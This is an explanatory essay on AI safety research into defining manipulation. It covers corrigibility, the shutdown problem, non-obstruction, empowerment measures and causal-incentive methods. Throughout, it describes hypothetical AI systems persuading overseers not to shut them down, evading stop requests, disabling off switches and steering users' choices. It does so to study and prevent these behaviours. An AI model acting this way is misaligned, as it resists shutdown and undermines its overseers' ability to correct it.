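# Can Manipulation by AI Be Defined Directly, or Only Through Its Effects?

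## Why AI safety needs a definition of manipulation

In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, *manipulation* means influence on a person's beliefs, wants or choices that is objectionable as influence. Acceptable influence, such as informing, explaining or advising, is called *counsel*. Researchers broadly agree that AI systems should offer counsel and avoid manipulation, but they disagree about what distinguishes the two, and no exact definition is generally accepted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes in its section on manipulation some persuasion that some people consider neutral or even beneficial, because the two are so hard to distinguish. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that current frameworks do not yet reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation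 in AI agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as answer questions.

### The off switch and the person beside it

A capable AI system cannot finish its task if its overseer switches it off, so it may have a reason to prevent that. It could disable the switch or talk the overseer out of using it. Engineers can guard against sabotage with locks, alarms or a second switch, but these do not help if the system has persuaded the overseer not to use a working switch.

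An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down and does not manipulate them about doing so. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion with four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports that they are broken. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems. It also "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers". Without this last requirement, a system could technically meet the other three by making sure its programmers never wanted to correct it.

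Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider a more everyday version, in which a highly competent future chatbot is trained with rewards for keeping people in conversation. It might ignore a request to stop, for instance by opening a new chat window, or shape the conversation so that the request never comes. They write that for the user to be in control, the chatbot must follow instructions fully and must not "inappropriately influence" the decision to disengage, a condition that depends mostly on what counts as inappropriate.

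Simple arithmetic shows why people expect such behaviour, but it requires three terms. In this literature, a *goal* is a payoff function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent or person prefers. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation, for example "carry on with the task unless the overseer asks for a stop". Because outcomes are uncertain, we compare policies by *expected value*, which is the sum of the payoffs of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

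Suppose finishing the task is worth 100 to the agent and shutting down on request is worth 20. If the agent keeps quiet, the overseer presses the shutdown button with probability 0.5, and the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If the agent tries to persuade the overseer not to press it, the effort reduces the value of the finished task to 95, but the probability of a press falls to 0.1. The expected value is then 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5, so an agent that maximises expected value will try to persuade the overseer.

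Soares and colleagues prove in general that when an action sacrifices some utility but makes a press of the shutdown button less likely, the agent does better by taking it if the shutdown payoff is low enough. With the numbers above, any payoff under 88.75 is low enough. If the programmers set the payoff too high, the agent instead gains by getting the button pressed, and might do deliberate harm to bring that about. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) points out that apparently benign goals can also generate deception, manipulation and resistance to shutdown as means to an end.

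But this calculation does not identify manipulation. The formula picks out actions that have some downside for the agent and make a shutdown less likely, and Soares and colleagues note that meeting this description is neither necessary nor sufficient for an action to be manipulative. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to ensure that a helper system it builds will accept correction. This may reassure the programmers and so make a shutdown less likely, but it manipulates no one. The figure of 87.5 is also the same whether the agent lied to the overseer or correctly showed her that switching it off at that moment would cut the power to a hospital.

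How strong the incentive will be in real systems is open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and that these could conflict with self-preservation. He also finds the existing experiments on shutdown resistance too limited to support predictions about catastrophes. If he is right, the problem may arise less often than many fear. But a definition is still needed, as Thorstad's own restatement of the shutdown problem illustrates. He sets aside the clause on manipulation and asks only that agents shut down on request, do not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Yet an AI that successfully argues against its own shutdown has prevented a request, and whether it was wrong to argue depends on how it did so.

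### Why a change of mind is not enough

An AI can change what people want just by giving them good information, so manipulation cannot be defined simply as changing what people want. Byrnes (2026) treats this problem as central in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He observes that people do not fully know what they want for the long-term future and are still working it out, and that even plain facts can alter what a person is trying to do.

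Max Harms, another researcher who works on corrigibility, answered Byrnes by distinguishing people's plans from the things they value for their own sake. An AI that tells someone the shop is closed changes his plan to go there but not those deeper values, so perhaps only changes to the deeper values are suspect. But conversations that nobody objects to can change them too. A nurse who took the job for the salary may come to value the work for itself after a colleague explains what it does for patients. Harms had conceded this point in 2024, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, which says that penalising an AI for every change in people's values would discourage even talk about the history of philosophy.

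An AI that never changed anyone's mind would be of little use. Byrnes thinks the most important job for advanced AI is to discover truths that matter and explain them to people. An explanation has usually failed if it doesn't change what the listener believes.

Any claim about what an AI changed also needs a comparison. A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as if the AI had been off or the person had started with other preferences. The *baseline* is the situation we compare the AI's effects with. The choice of baseline can determine whether the AI counts as having changed a decision. For example, suppose the overseer talks with the AI and then leaves the switch alone. If the baseline is the AI staying silent, she would have pressed the switch, so the AI changed her decision. If the baseline is her knowing everything relevant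 from the start, she might have left it alone anyway, in which case the AI only brought her sooner to the decision she would have reached with full information.

Three cases from the debate are useful for trying definitions on.

- A customer asks an AI adviser to help her choose a pair of shoes. She buys the blue ones, and would have bought them whatever taste she had come in with. So does everyone else who asks. (The case is Alex Turner's, an alignment researcher whose proposal comes up below.)
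- An overseer intends to switch an AI off. The AI talks with her, and by the end she no longer wants to. The switch was in working order throughout.
- An AI tells a listener intense stories about the suffering of farmed pigs, all of them true. Afterwards he cares more about pigs than he did before. Harms raised this one in his reply to Byrnes, as the counterpart to the closed shop.

### What a definition would be used for

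People want a definition of manipulation for at least four purposes, and these make different demands on it.

Developers could use a definition of manipulation as a training target, rewarding a system for avoiding manipulation or penalizing it for manipulating. The definition would then have to hold up against a system searching for ways to increase its reward. Soares and colleagues considered penalties for deception and manipulation and found the approach generally unsatisfactory. An agent that expects its programmers to replace its goal still gains by convincing them that the goal is the right one. A penalty leaves that incentive in place and gives the agent a reason to look for unusual ways to influence their beliefs that the definition does not cover. Soares and colleagues consider this search dangerous even if it finds nothing, so a definition without loopholes would not fully satisfy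 them. They would prefer a system in which the incentive never arises.

A constraint, by contrast, rules out some policies and lets the system pursue its task with any that remain. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that replaces the term "manipulation" with a condition on the human, which they call *vigilance*. A person is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse for them in expectation. The system may choose only policies that keep the person vigilant with certainty, obey every shutdown request, and ensure that a shutdown would leave the person no worse off than some neutral level. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that checking for vigilance requires knowing what is good for the person, and that a system with this knowledge could simply act on it, with much less need for instructions.

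Evaluators use the definition to test a system that already exists. It can be rougher than a training target, provided that the system was not trained against it, but it must be based on things evaluators can observe. The 2015 clause is about what a system must not "attempt", which is a matter of intention. Carey and Everitt note that a definition based on behaviour and its consequences is easier to test, because it requires no access to the agent's internals and no assumptions about its design.

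Observable evidence of manipulation includes both the manner of a model's influence and its results, and tests based on one or the other can rate the same model differently. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 participants at Google DeepMind. They counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages and measured how far participants changed their beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the model's success in influencing people.

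Finally, theorists need a definition that can serve as an assumption in a proof. Carey and Everitt show that if a system obeys shutdown requests, keeps its overseer vigilant and meets the condition about harmless shutdown, then its expected value for the person is at least neutral. An assumption in a theorem must be exact, but it doesn't have to be measurable. However, anyone who wants to apply the theorem to an actual system must show that the overseer is vigilant.

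### Direct and indirect definitions

A *direct definition* specifies what manipulation consists in, such as an aim, a causal route, a manner of influence or a lack of endorsement. An *indirect definition* sets a condition on what people can still achieve with the AI running, without mentioning manipulation. The condition is meant to rule out the harm that manipulation does.

In 2020, Turner wrote that he would not be surprised to find a good formalism that accounts for manipulation indirectly, but would be surprised to find one that does so directly. "Unwanted manipulation" felt to him like the wrong question because the notion lacks a kind of "conceptual crispness". He drew an analogy with learning. One could try to measure, in bits, how much a particular person is learning at a given moment. Computational neuroscientists can instead put an upper limit on the information a brain can exchange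 with its environment, and so on how quickly anyone can learn about their surroundings, without measuring what any particular person has learned. Turner offered this as a hunch in a footnote. Whether it holds for manipulation depends on whether an indirect criterion correctly classifies the cases of the shoes, switches and pigs.

His own candidate is non-obstruction, which requires that turning on the AI not leave people less able to pursue any of a broad set of goals they might have. Those who prefer a direct definition disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Some say an AI manipulates when it aims to steer a person towards a particular belief or decision. Others focus on how the AI influences people, especially through deception and methods that bypass a person's capacity to reason. Still others ask whether the person would endorse the change, or trusts the process that produced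 it. After reviewing the candidates he could find, Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no exact definition that would be useful for building safe AI.

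## Defining manipulation through lost human options

Non-obstruction grew out of work on side effects. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the fact that designers often give an agent the wrong reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour. The designers can correct the rule once they notice the mistake, but by then the agent may have done something irreversible, such as a factory robot breaking an expensive machine.

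The designers cannot tell the robot to protect whatever the correct rule will require, because they do not yet know what that is. But serious damage tends to set back many goals at once. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that involves the widgets it makes. So an agent that stays able to pursue a wide range of goals will often stay able to pursue the right one.

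*Attainable utility preservation* turns this idea into a penalty. An agent's attainable utility for a goal is the total reward it could expect if it pursued that goal as well as possible from now on. The designers supply some auxiliary goals, and at each step the agent compares an action with doing nothing:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |attainable utility after acting − attainable utility after doing nothing|

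adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The scale is the sum of the attainable utilities after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, with attainable utilities of 10 and 6 if it waits, and a shortcut through the machinery would lower only the first, to 4. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 16. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, taking the shortcut reduces the robot's reward by about 0.25, so it takes the longer route unless the time saved adds more reward than that. The penalty is an example of an *impact measure*, a number for how much an AI's behaviour changes the world or people's options compared with a baseline.

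Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a square without side effects such as wedging a crate into a corner or disabling its own off switch. They drew the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. This suggests that the abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting a few can also protect one that nobody listed. However, a version that learned by trial and error, with no model of its surroundings, still disabled the off switch, because a penalty calculated only one step ahead was too small for a consequence that came later. Turner returned to the method in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

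All of this concerns what the *agent* can still do, but an agent could keep its own options intact while persuading its overseer to give up hers. In 2020 Turner applied the same quantity to the person instead, counting only losses because a gain in what people can do is usually welcome. The 2019 penalty also counts gains, since an agent that hides from its designers to avoid shutdown has gained abilities.

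### A game with pancakes, donuts and dogs

Turner's setting is a game played by a person and an AI. The person first decides whether to turn the AI on. If she leaves it off, she chooses between donuts and dogs. If she turns it on, the AI chooses among pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends.

Suppose dogs are worth 1 to her, donuts 0.5 and pancakes 0.2. If the AI always picks pancakes, turning it on leaves her with 0.2 when she could have had 1. No other fixed choice suits everyone either. Always picking donuts is worse for people who prefer dogs to donuts, and always picking dogs is worse for people who prefer donuts. The person's preferences affect how the game ends only when the AI is off. When it is on, how well she does depends on whether the programmers guessed her preferences correctly.

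An AI is *non-obstructive* with respect to a set of goals S if turning it on makes the person no worse off for any of them:

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every goal P in S

V(P, on) is the payoff the person can expect for goal P with the AI running, and V(P, off) is the payoff she can expect with it off. In both cases she follows pol(P), the policy she would follow if her goal were P, given her actual abilities. V is therefore the person's own attainable utility. Turner allows the condition to tolerate a very small loss, applies it over a fixed period such as a year, and excludes from S silly goals such as "nobody ever turns on an AI", which any AI obstructs.

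The AI does not know P, but it can satisfy the condition without relying on luck by using the person's own policy, which does depend on P. Suppose the game is changed so that she can make a request once the AI is on, and the AI carries it out. Someone who wants dogs asks for dogs and gets them, and someone who wants pancakes does better than she could have done alone. A single AI policy, "provide what she asks for", satisfies the condition for every goal in the game, and the programmers don't have to guess anything.

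This is why Turner wants S to be broad. In his simplified setting, people have a true payoff function but do not know what it is, so even if engineers could align an AI perfectly with one goal, they might pick the wrong one. He pictures attainable utility as a landscape, with possible goals along the ground and the person's prospects for each as the height. An AI devoted to making paperclips would raise one narrow spike and flatten almost everything else. A non-obstructive AI does not lower the landscape anywhere in S. Designers can still deliberately leave goals out of S. For example, an AI that helps with everything except torture is non-obstructive with respect to any set that excludes torture.

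### Why a manipulative AI fails

The definition covers manipulation because pol(P) describes a real person, with limited time and limited resistance to clever talk. An ideal reasoner who wanted the AI off would press the switch whatever it told her, but the AI might talk a real overseer out of it, which would lower her attainable utility.

Suppose the overseer who meant to switch the AI off has one of two goals. Finishing the task is worth 1 to her under the first goal and −1 under the second, and leaving the AI off from the start is worth 0 under either. If the switch works and the AI doesn't interfere, she lets it finish under the first goal and stops it in time under the second. Her payoffs are then 1 and 0, so under either goal she does no worse than if the AI had stayed off. If the AI instead talks her out of pressing the switch whichever goal she has, her payoffs are 1 and −1. The AI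 then fails the test, because under the second goal she would have done better with the AI off.

Accurate evidence from the AI about the task would instead have given her good reason to let it finish if she had the first goal, and to stop it if she had the second. An AI can therefore talk to its overseer, and even change her mind, without obstructing her.

Whether an AI obstructs someone depends on that person as well as on the AI. An overseer who always sees through an AI's tricks loses nothing to them. Turner gives the extreme case that if people were superintelligent themselves, they might lose very little by turning on a superintelligent paperclip maker.

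The definition does not refer to the AI's intentions. Turner applies it to simple software tools and even to hiring decisions. A pocket calculator is non-obstructive for ordinary goals such as painting cars green or eating cake. Leaving out intentions is convenient for evaluators, but it also means that a well-meaning AI would be obstructive if activating it happened to set off a nuclear bomb through a long chain of accidents. Turner accepts this because he is defining the AI's actual impact. One commenter objected that an AI with good intentions is likely to behave well in many environments, whereas a verdict based on outcomes holds only for the environment in question. Turner agreed that knowing an agent's intentions lets one make fewer assumptions about its environment.

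Non-obstruction also differs from corrigibility. An AI might be willing to accept correction but act so fast that nobody can correct it in time, which can obstruct people without manipulating anyone. An AI that refuses all correction would still be non-obstructive if it greatly increased what people can do and left their future to them. Turner regards corrigibility mainly as a practical way to get non-obstruction, because it is hard to know in advance that an AI will leave a wide range of goals unharmed. Carey and Everitt have since analysed the relationship formally.

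Under the indirect definition, an AI must still understand people. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, observed that the strongest protection against manipulation requires knowledge of human values. Turner thinks his framework explains why. To keep every attainable utility from falling, an AI must know which kinds of persuasion help a person pursue her goal and which exploit weaknesses in her policy. He also suggests an easier option, in which the AI makes people more capable in general and then lets them take over, without needing to work out what they want. He offers the definition as a way to think clearly about what an AI should do. He does not claim that anyone could write down pol for a real person, and he leaves open how to build such an AI.

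### Limiting the harm without defining the act

Some numbers make Turner's analogy with learning easier to assess. A channel's *capacity* is the most information it can carry. If the capacity is 100 bits a second, nobody can learn more than 6,000 bits about their surroundings through the channel in a minute, however learning is defined.

Non-obstruction gives a similar guarantee. If a person's attainable utility for her goal has not fallen, the AI has left her at least as able to achieve that goal as if it had been off. People who disagree about whether flattery is manipulative can still agree on this. The guarantee also covers methods of influence that nobody has thought of yet, because any method that leaves people worse off violates the limit on losses. The loopholes that worried Soares and colleagues therefore matter less here. This is probably the best reason to prefer an indirect definition.

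The analogy also shows two gaps in such a guarantee. First, Turner restricts his example to a person "without logical uncertainty", someone who already knows everything that follows from what she knows. Real people learn a great deal just by thinking, and a limit on incoming information does not restrict that. Second, a limit on the total does not identify individual episodes. Knowing that someone learned at most 6,000 bits in a minute does not tell us which sentence taught her something. Similarly, an AI could steer a person's decision and make up for it elsewhere without lowering her attainable utility.

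### The shoe shop in numbers

Turner's example was a customer who ends up with blue shoes whatever her taste. He wrote that she is probably being manipulated, and also obstructed with respect to most of the preferences she might have had. A small calculation shows that one of these claims can be true without the other.

Suppose each shopper's favourite colour is blue, red or green, with equal probability. A pair in that colour has utility 1, and any other pair has utility 0. Shoppers on their own get their favourite colour 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, perhaps because the lighting is poor. Attainable utility is then 0.8 for each of the three goals.

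We can also calculate how much a purchase reveals about the shopper's taste. *Mutual information* measures, in bits, how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Before we know anything about the shopper, the three possible purchases are equally likely, so our uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Once we know her favourite colour, the chances are 80%, 10% and 10%, and our uncertainty falls to about 0.92 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.66 bits.

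Suppose an AI now sells everyone blue shoes. Attainable utility rises from 0.8 to 1 for shoppers who like blue and falls to 0 for the rest, so the AI is obstructive. The shared information falls from 0.66 bits to 0, because a sale no longer reveals anything about the buyer. Both of Turner's claims hold here. The table includes other ways the AI might behave.

| What the AI does | Payoff if the favourite is blue / red / green | Does any goal lose? | Information shared by purchase and preference |
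|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shoppers choose alone) | 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.8 | – | 0.66 bits |
| Sells everyone blue | 1 / 0 / 0 | Yes | 0 bits |
| Sells everyone blue and adds a gift worth 0.9 | 1.9 / 0.9 / 0.9 | No | 0 bits |
| Sells green to those who like red, blue to those who like green, red to those who like blue | 0 / 0 / 0 | Yes | 1.58 bits |
| Finds each shopper's favourite colour | 1 / 1 / 1 | No | 1.58 bits |

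The gift matters most for the definition of manipulation. Every shopper leaves better off than she would have been alone, so the AI is non-obstructive. Yet it decided every purchase, whatever the shoppers wanted. Anyone who thought it manipulative to sell everyone blue shoes will probably still think so, since the gift does not change how the AI got people to buy them. Turner could answer that the steering no longer matters, because he holds that we should care only about how an AI affects people's ability to pursue their goals, and not about how it does so. But he also describes manipulative policies as those that reliably steer a person into a certain kind of action regardless of what she might have preferred, and this description exactly fits the AI with the gift.

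Using the shared information as the test instead gives the wrong answer when people have the same interests. Suppose the red and green shoes fall apart within a week, the blue ones last, and every shopper cares only about durability. Shoppers who do not know which shoes last still choose by colour. Those who like blue get a durable pair 80% of the time, and the others only 10% of the time. An honest AI tells them about the shoes, and they all buy blue. Everyone's payoff rises to 1, but purchases are now independent of favourite colour, so the shared information drops from 0.66 bits to 0, as it did when the AI sold everyone blue.

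A defender of this test can reply that favourite colour was the wrong thing to vary. A theatre director, for example, might need shoes that will fall apart on stage. The honest AI's advice would lead her to the red pair, while an AI bent on selling blue would still sell her blue. So with the honest AI, the choice depends on what people want, even if almost everyone wants the same thing. If only one shopper in a hundred is such a director, however, the purchase gives only about 0.08 bits of information about the shopper's goal, so a measure that depends on how common each goal is will barely distinguish honest advice from steering. It is better to measure how much a purchase *could* reveal under the most informative mix of goals. An even mix of directors and ordinary shoppers gives 1 bit for the honest AI and still 0 for the other.

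If we average attainable utility across goals instead of checking each goal, the result also depends on how common each goal is. Suppose there are fifty equally likely goals, each with an attainable utility of 0.8, and an AI reduces one of them to zero. The average falls by only 0.8 ÷ 50, or 0.016. If the AI also improves each of the other forty-nine by 0.02, the average goes up. The AI still fails non-obstruction, which checks each goal separately, because people with the ruined goal have lost all the utility they could have attained.

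Turner defines a person's *power* as this kind of average, taken over some distribution of goals, and points out that a non-obstructive AI cannot reduce it for any distribution over S. Conversely, an AI that does not reduce power for any distribution over S must be non-obstructive. If it left the person worse off under even one goal, the average would fall for a distribution that puts all its weight on that goal. This strict condition is useful when nobody knows which goal is the real one.

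There are therefore two indirect tests. A *no-loss test* requires that people do no worse with the AI on than off, whichever goal in the set they have. Non-obstruction is one example. A *dependence test* requires that people's choices still depend on what they want. Neither test implies the other, since the AI with the gift passes only the no-loss test and the AI that sells everyone a colour they dislike passes only the dependence test. Because their results differ in cases that people care about, someone who prefers an indirect definition still has to decide which kind of harm it should rule out.

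### Measuring how far people can change the AI

Turner's next proposal belongs with the dependence tests, but it concerns the AI's policy rather than the person's purchases. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, published in 2021, he measures how much control a person has over what the AI will later do. The setting is a game in which the players' actions can change each other's policies. The measure is

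C = max over p of I(human policy now ; AI policy at a later time n)

where I is mutual information, given the current state and the AI's current policy. The distribution p covers the policies that the person could actually think of and carry out, and the maximum picks the distribution that reveals the most control. If different human policies would lead to eight different AI policies, each of them reliably, then C is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the AI gets every possible overseer to program the same new policy, C is 0. The person has "corrected" the AI, but the result does not depend on anything about her.

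Turner imagines a person and an AI who disagree about whether to paint a room red or blue. The person can make an ordinary or a determined attempt at a colour, and can reprogram the AI through a terminal. The AI can persuade, manipulate, force a colour or disable the terminal. Persuasion overrides an ordinary attempt but not a determined one, so the person can still get what she wants, and C does not fall. Manipulation can work whatever the person does, and when it works it also cancels any attempt to reprogram the AI. If she has eight replacement policies to choose from and manipulation works half the time, she has only 1.5 bits of control in one turn instead of 3.

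Disabling the terminal at the start or forcing a colour reduces C to its minimum. Turner points out that for almost any reward that depends only on the state of the room, the AI's best policy is to force one colour or the other. An agent that simply maximises such a reward will therefore leave people no control over it.

A commenter noticed that Turner writes the difference between persuasion and manipulation into the rules of the game, when a definition should supply it. In a real application, someone would have to specify which kinds of influence override a person, and the AI could use any kind they forgot to include. Turner replied that he was offering an interesting measurement, not a solution.

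Even as a measurement, C is incomplete. It doesn't account for the harm involved in a correction, so an AI that killed its overseer just before making the change she had asked for could score highly. An AI that always did the opposite of what she asked could also score highly, because its policy would still depend on hers. *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* raises the problem of deciding which policies a person could really carry out. A person might be locked in a box with a computer that gives full control over the AI to anyone who enters the right password. If guessing the password counts as one of her policies, the AI scores as highly corrigible. An AI that tried to maximise C might also let people change only how it would behave in situations that will never arise. Turner agrees that it would not be safe for a capable AI to optimise the measure, and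 calls it only "a shard" of the intuition behind corrigibility.

Another commenter objects that C counts good and bad policies alike. Suppose there are 10³⁰ AI policies that would be good for us and 10⁵⁰ that would be bad. C would be about 100 bits if people could choose freely among only the good ones, and about 166 bits if they could choose freely among only the bad ones. If people could choose from both groups and then lost access to every good policy, C would fall by less than a billionth of a bit. The commenter suggests weighting changes by how much people would want them, and thinks non-obstruction captures what matters much better because it is about payoffs from the start.

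Max Harms, who raised the case of the pigs, has worked on a measure that combines dependence with payoffs. It defines a person's power as how much better things turn out, by her values, when those values guide her actions than when someone else's unrelated values do. For the unaided shoppers, power is 0.8 − 0.33, or about 0.47, where 0.33 is the chance that a purchase guided by a stranger's taste matches the shopper's own. When the AI sells everyone blue, power is 0. Adding the gift leaves it at 0, since everyone receives the gift whoever makes the choice. When the AI sells everyone a colour they dislike, power is −0.33. On these cases the measure does better than either non-obstruction or shared information alone.

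Harms's measure fails where everyone wants the same thing. In the earlier example of the shop where only the blue shoes last, a dishonest AI could persuade every shopper to buy red, leaving them all with nothing of value. But since the shoppers all had the same goal, it made no difference whose values guided the purchase, before or after the AI arrived, so the measured power stays at 0. This AI clearly violates non-obstruction. Because Harms's measure is an average, it would also hardly change if one goal in fifty were lost.

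Researchers have nevertheless begun to treat empowerment as a training goal. Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. Such systems would value even their own survival only as a means of keeping those people in control. Harms has since found serious flaws in his own mathematical version of this objective, and now says it would give an agent an incentive to ruin the universe.

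## Defining manipulation by what the AI is aiming at

Stuart Armstrong has argued that even a simple definition could stop some kinds of manipulation. A manipulator wants a particular outcome and uses another person to get it. Engineers could therefore list outcomes that the AI must not aim at, such as the overseer leaving the off switch alone. The list would also rule out more direct ways to get the same outcome, such as cutting the switch's wire, and engineers wouldn't need a theory of the overseer's mind to write it.

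Defining manipulation by the AI's aim explains what was wrong in the shop where every customer left with blue shoes and a gift. None of the customers was worse off, but the AI was trying to get them to make a particular purchase.

Armstrong thinks deception is much harder to define. An honest speaker should presumably leave the listener with more accurate beliefs, but whether a message does so depends on the listener, and sometimes a lie works better than the truth. For example, if there is a 30% chance of a flood and a resident halves every forecast he hears, telling him 60% leaves him with the right figure.

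Engineers might instead try to test for understanding through behaviour. One AI explains some facts to a person, and a second AI, which can observe only the person, tries to reconstruct them. If it succeeds, the person has apparently understood. But Armstrong warns that this rewards the first AI for making the person behave in a certain way, whatever he believes. For example, the first AI could get him to tap out the facts in a code that means nothing to him, and the second AI could still reconstruct them. Armstrong concluded that deception should probably be treated as a separate problem from corrigibility.

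His proposal for defining manipulation still needs an exact account of what it means for an AI to aim at something. Researchers have tried to provide one using causal diagrams.

### The incentive to control a decision

A *causal influence diagram* shows variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, and marks which variable the agent chooses and which one is its reward. For the overseer and the off switch, three variables are enough:

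AI's message → overseer's decision → AI's reward

Another arrow runs directly from the message to the reward, because persuasion takes effort. In the earlier example, the AI's reward was 100 for a finished task, or 95 if it had tried to persuade, and 20 for a shutdown. Its expected reward was 60 if it stayed silent and 87.5 if it tried to persuade.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive* by means of a hypothetical change. Take the agent's best policy, and let one variable X respond as though the agent had chosen differently, while the agent's choice affects everything else as before. The agent has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy,

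expected reward with X as it would be under another choice ≠ expected reward

Here the best policy is to persuade. If everything else stayed the same but the overseer responded as though the AI had kept quiet, she would press the button half the time, and the expected reward would fall from 87.5 to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 20 = 57.5. The AI therefore has an incentive to control her decision.

Designers can look for such incentives before they build anything. A diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's choice through X to its reward. The path shows only that the incentive is possible, because X may not affect the reward once the numbers are filled in. A system that recommends articles might get more reward if its users had started out with different opinions, but it has no control incentive on those original opinions, because it cannot change them.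 There is also no incentive when X makes no difference to the reward, even if every optimal policy changes X in the same way as a side effect.

### Taking the incentive away

One way to remove the incentive is to make the AI indifferent to whether it is shut down. *Utility indifference* does this by adding a reward for shutdown, which raises the value of a shutdown to what the AI would have expected from carrying on. The added reward is 80 if the AI keeps quiet, making a shutdown worth 100, and 75 if it tries persuasion, making a shutdown worth 95. The AI now expects 100 from silence and 95 from persuasion, however likely the overseer is to press the button.

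Carey and Everitt point out that this method does not require the agent to look after equipment that it needs only for shutting down, make sure that it receives the right instruction, or avoid building helper systems that resist correction. Suppose that checking the switch's cable reduces the value of the finished task by 1, so that the AI expects 99 instead of 100. The AI has no reason to check the cable, because the compensation already makes a shutdown worth as much as carrying on, and it would get nothing in return for the lost value.

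*Causal indifference* deals with this by scoring the AI as if it could not affect the person's decision. Suppose the designers score every action as if the overseer would press the button with probability 0.5 whatever the AI did. Persuasion then scores 57.5 and silence scores 60, so the AI stays silent. It also has a reason to prepare for a shutdown. If the reward after a press is 20 when the switch works and 0 when a broken cable keeps the AI running, checking the cable scores 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 20 = 59.5, and neglecting it scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

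Causal indifference removes the AI's incentive to mislead a person, but as Carey and Everitt also note, it gives the AI no incentive to inform the person properly. Suppose the overseer does not realise that the AI's task will erase the only backup of her files. Warning her would reduce the value of the finished task by 1 and could help only by changing her decision. The scoring ignores any such change, so a warning scores 59.5 and silence scores 60.

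Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the approach to agents that act over many steps. They divide the world into a robust part, where designers know what to reward, and a *delicate* part, which is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A media company may know exactly how to price the bandwidth its recommendations use, but not which preferences its users ought to have. Ranking those preferences might itself be unethical. So the designers give the agent credit only for effects that reach its reward without passing through the delicate part:

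score of an action = expected reward from the action, with the delicate part as it would have been under a default

The default might be the preferences people would have under a policy the designers trust, a forecast of how their preferences would change naturally, or their present preferences. It must not depend on the agent's current action, because then the agent would again have an incentive to change people's preferences. With a suitable default, the agent cannot improve its score by changing those preferences, but it is not trying to keep them constant either.

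Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and collects 10. When the designers treat his position as delicate and score the agent as if he were always on the path, it takes the long path. If he ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short one. In one version, the agent acts at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushes him in by accident and then uses the open path.

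Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to changes in its surroundings without deliberately causing them. But the agent's score also gives it no reason to pull the man out. Similarly, an AI that accidentally confused its overseer would have no reason to correct her.

### Influence without an incentive

The second experiment shows that an AI can go on changing people after it has lost any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earned a reward for each click, and users who clicked became more likely to return. Users were also assumed to grow more interested in whatever topics they saw. The designers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust because they thought a service may win customers by being good but should not try to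 reshape their tastes.

Path-specific scoring slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, without much loss of accuracy. Even a system that chose articles at random changed preferences somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing people the topics they already liked.

For this reason Farquhar and colleagues add a condition they call *stability*. A part of the world is stable if influence that isn't aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences from many directions. But if the articles that most interest someone also happen to radicalise him, a system that aims only to interest him will radicalise him too. An example like this can prove instability, but nobody knows how to prove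 stability.

Defenders of an aim-based definition can reply that this is harm without manipulation, just as a careless driver can kill someone without being a murderer. That is a reasonable way to define the term, but a developer who wants to protect users needs to prevent this kind of harm as well as manipulation.

The method also requires a lot of information. Designers must draw the right diagram, observe at least part of what people believe, and estimate what they would have believed under the default. Beyond a single step, experiments generally cannot settle these estimates without further assumptions, although a simulation can. Someone must also decide which parts of a person are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. Armstrong's list of forbidden outcomes is simple to apply, but someone must write it first.

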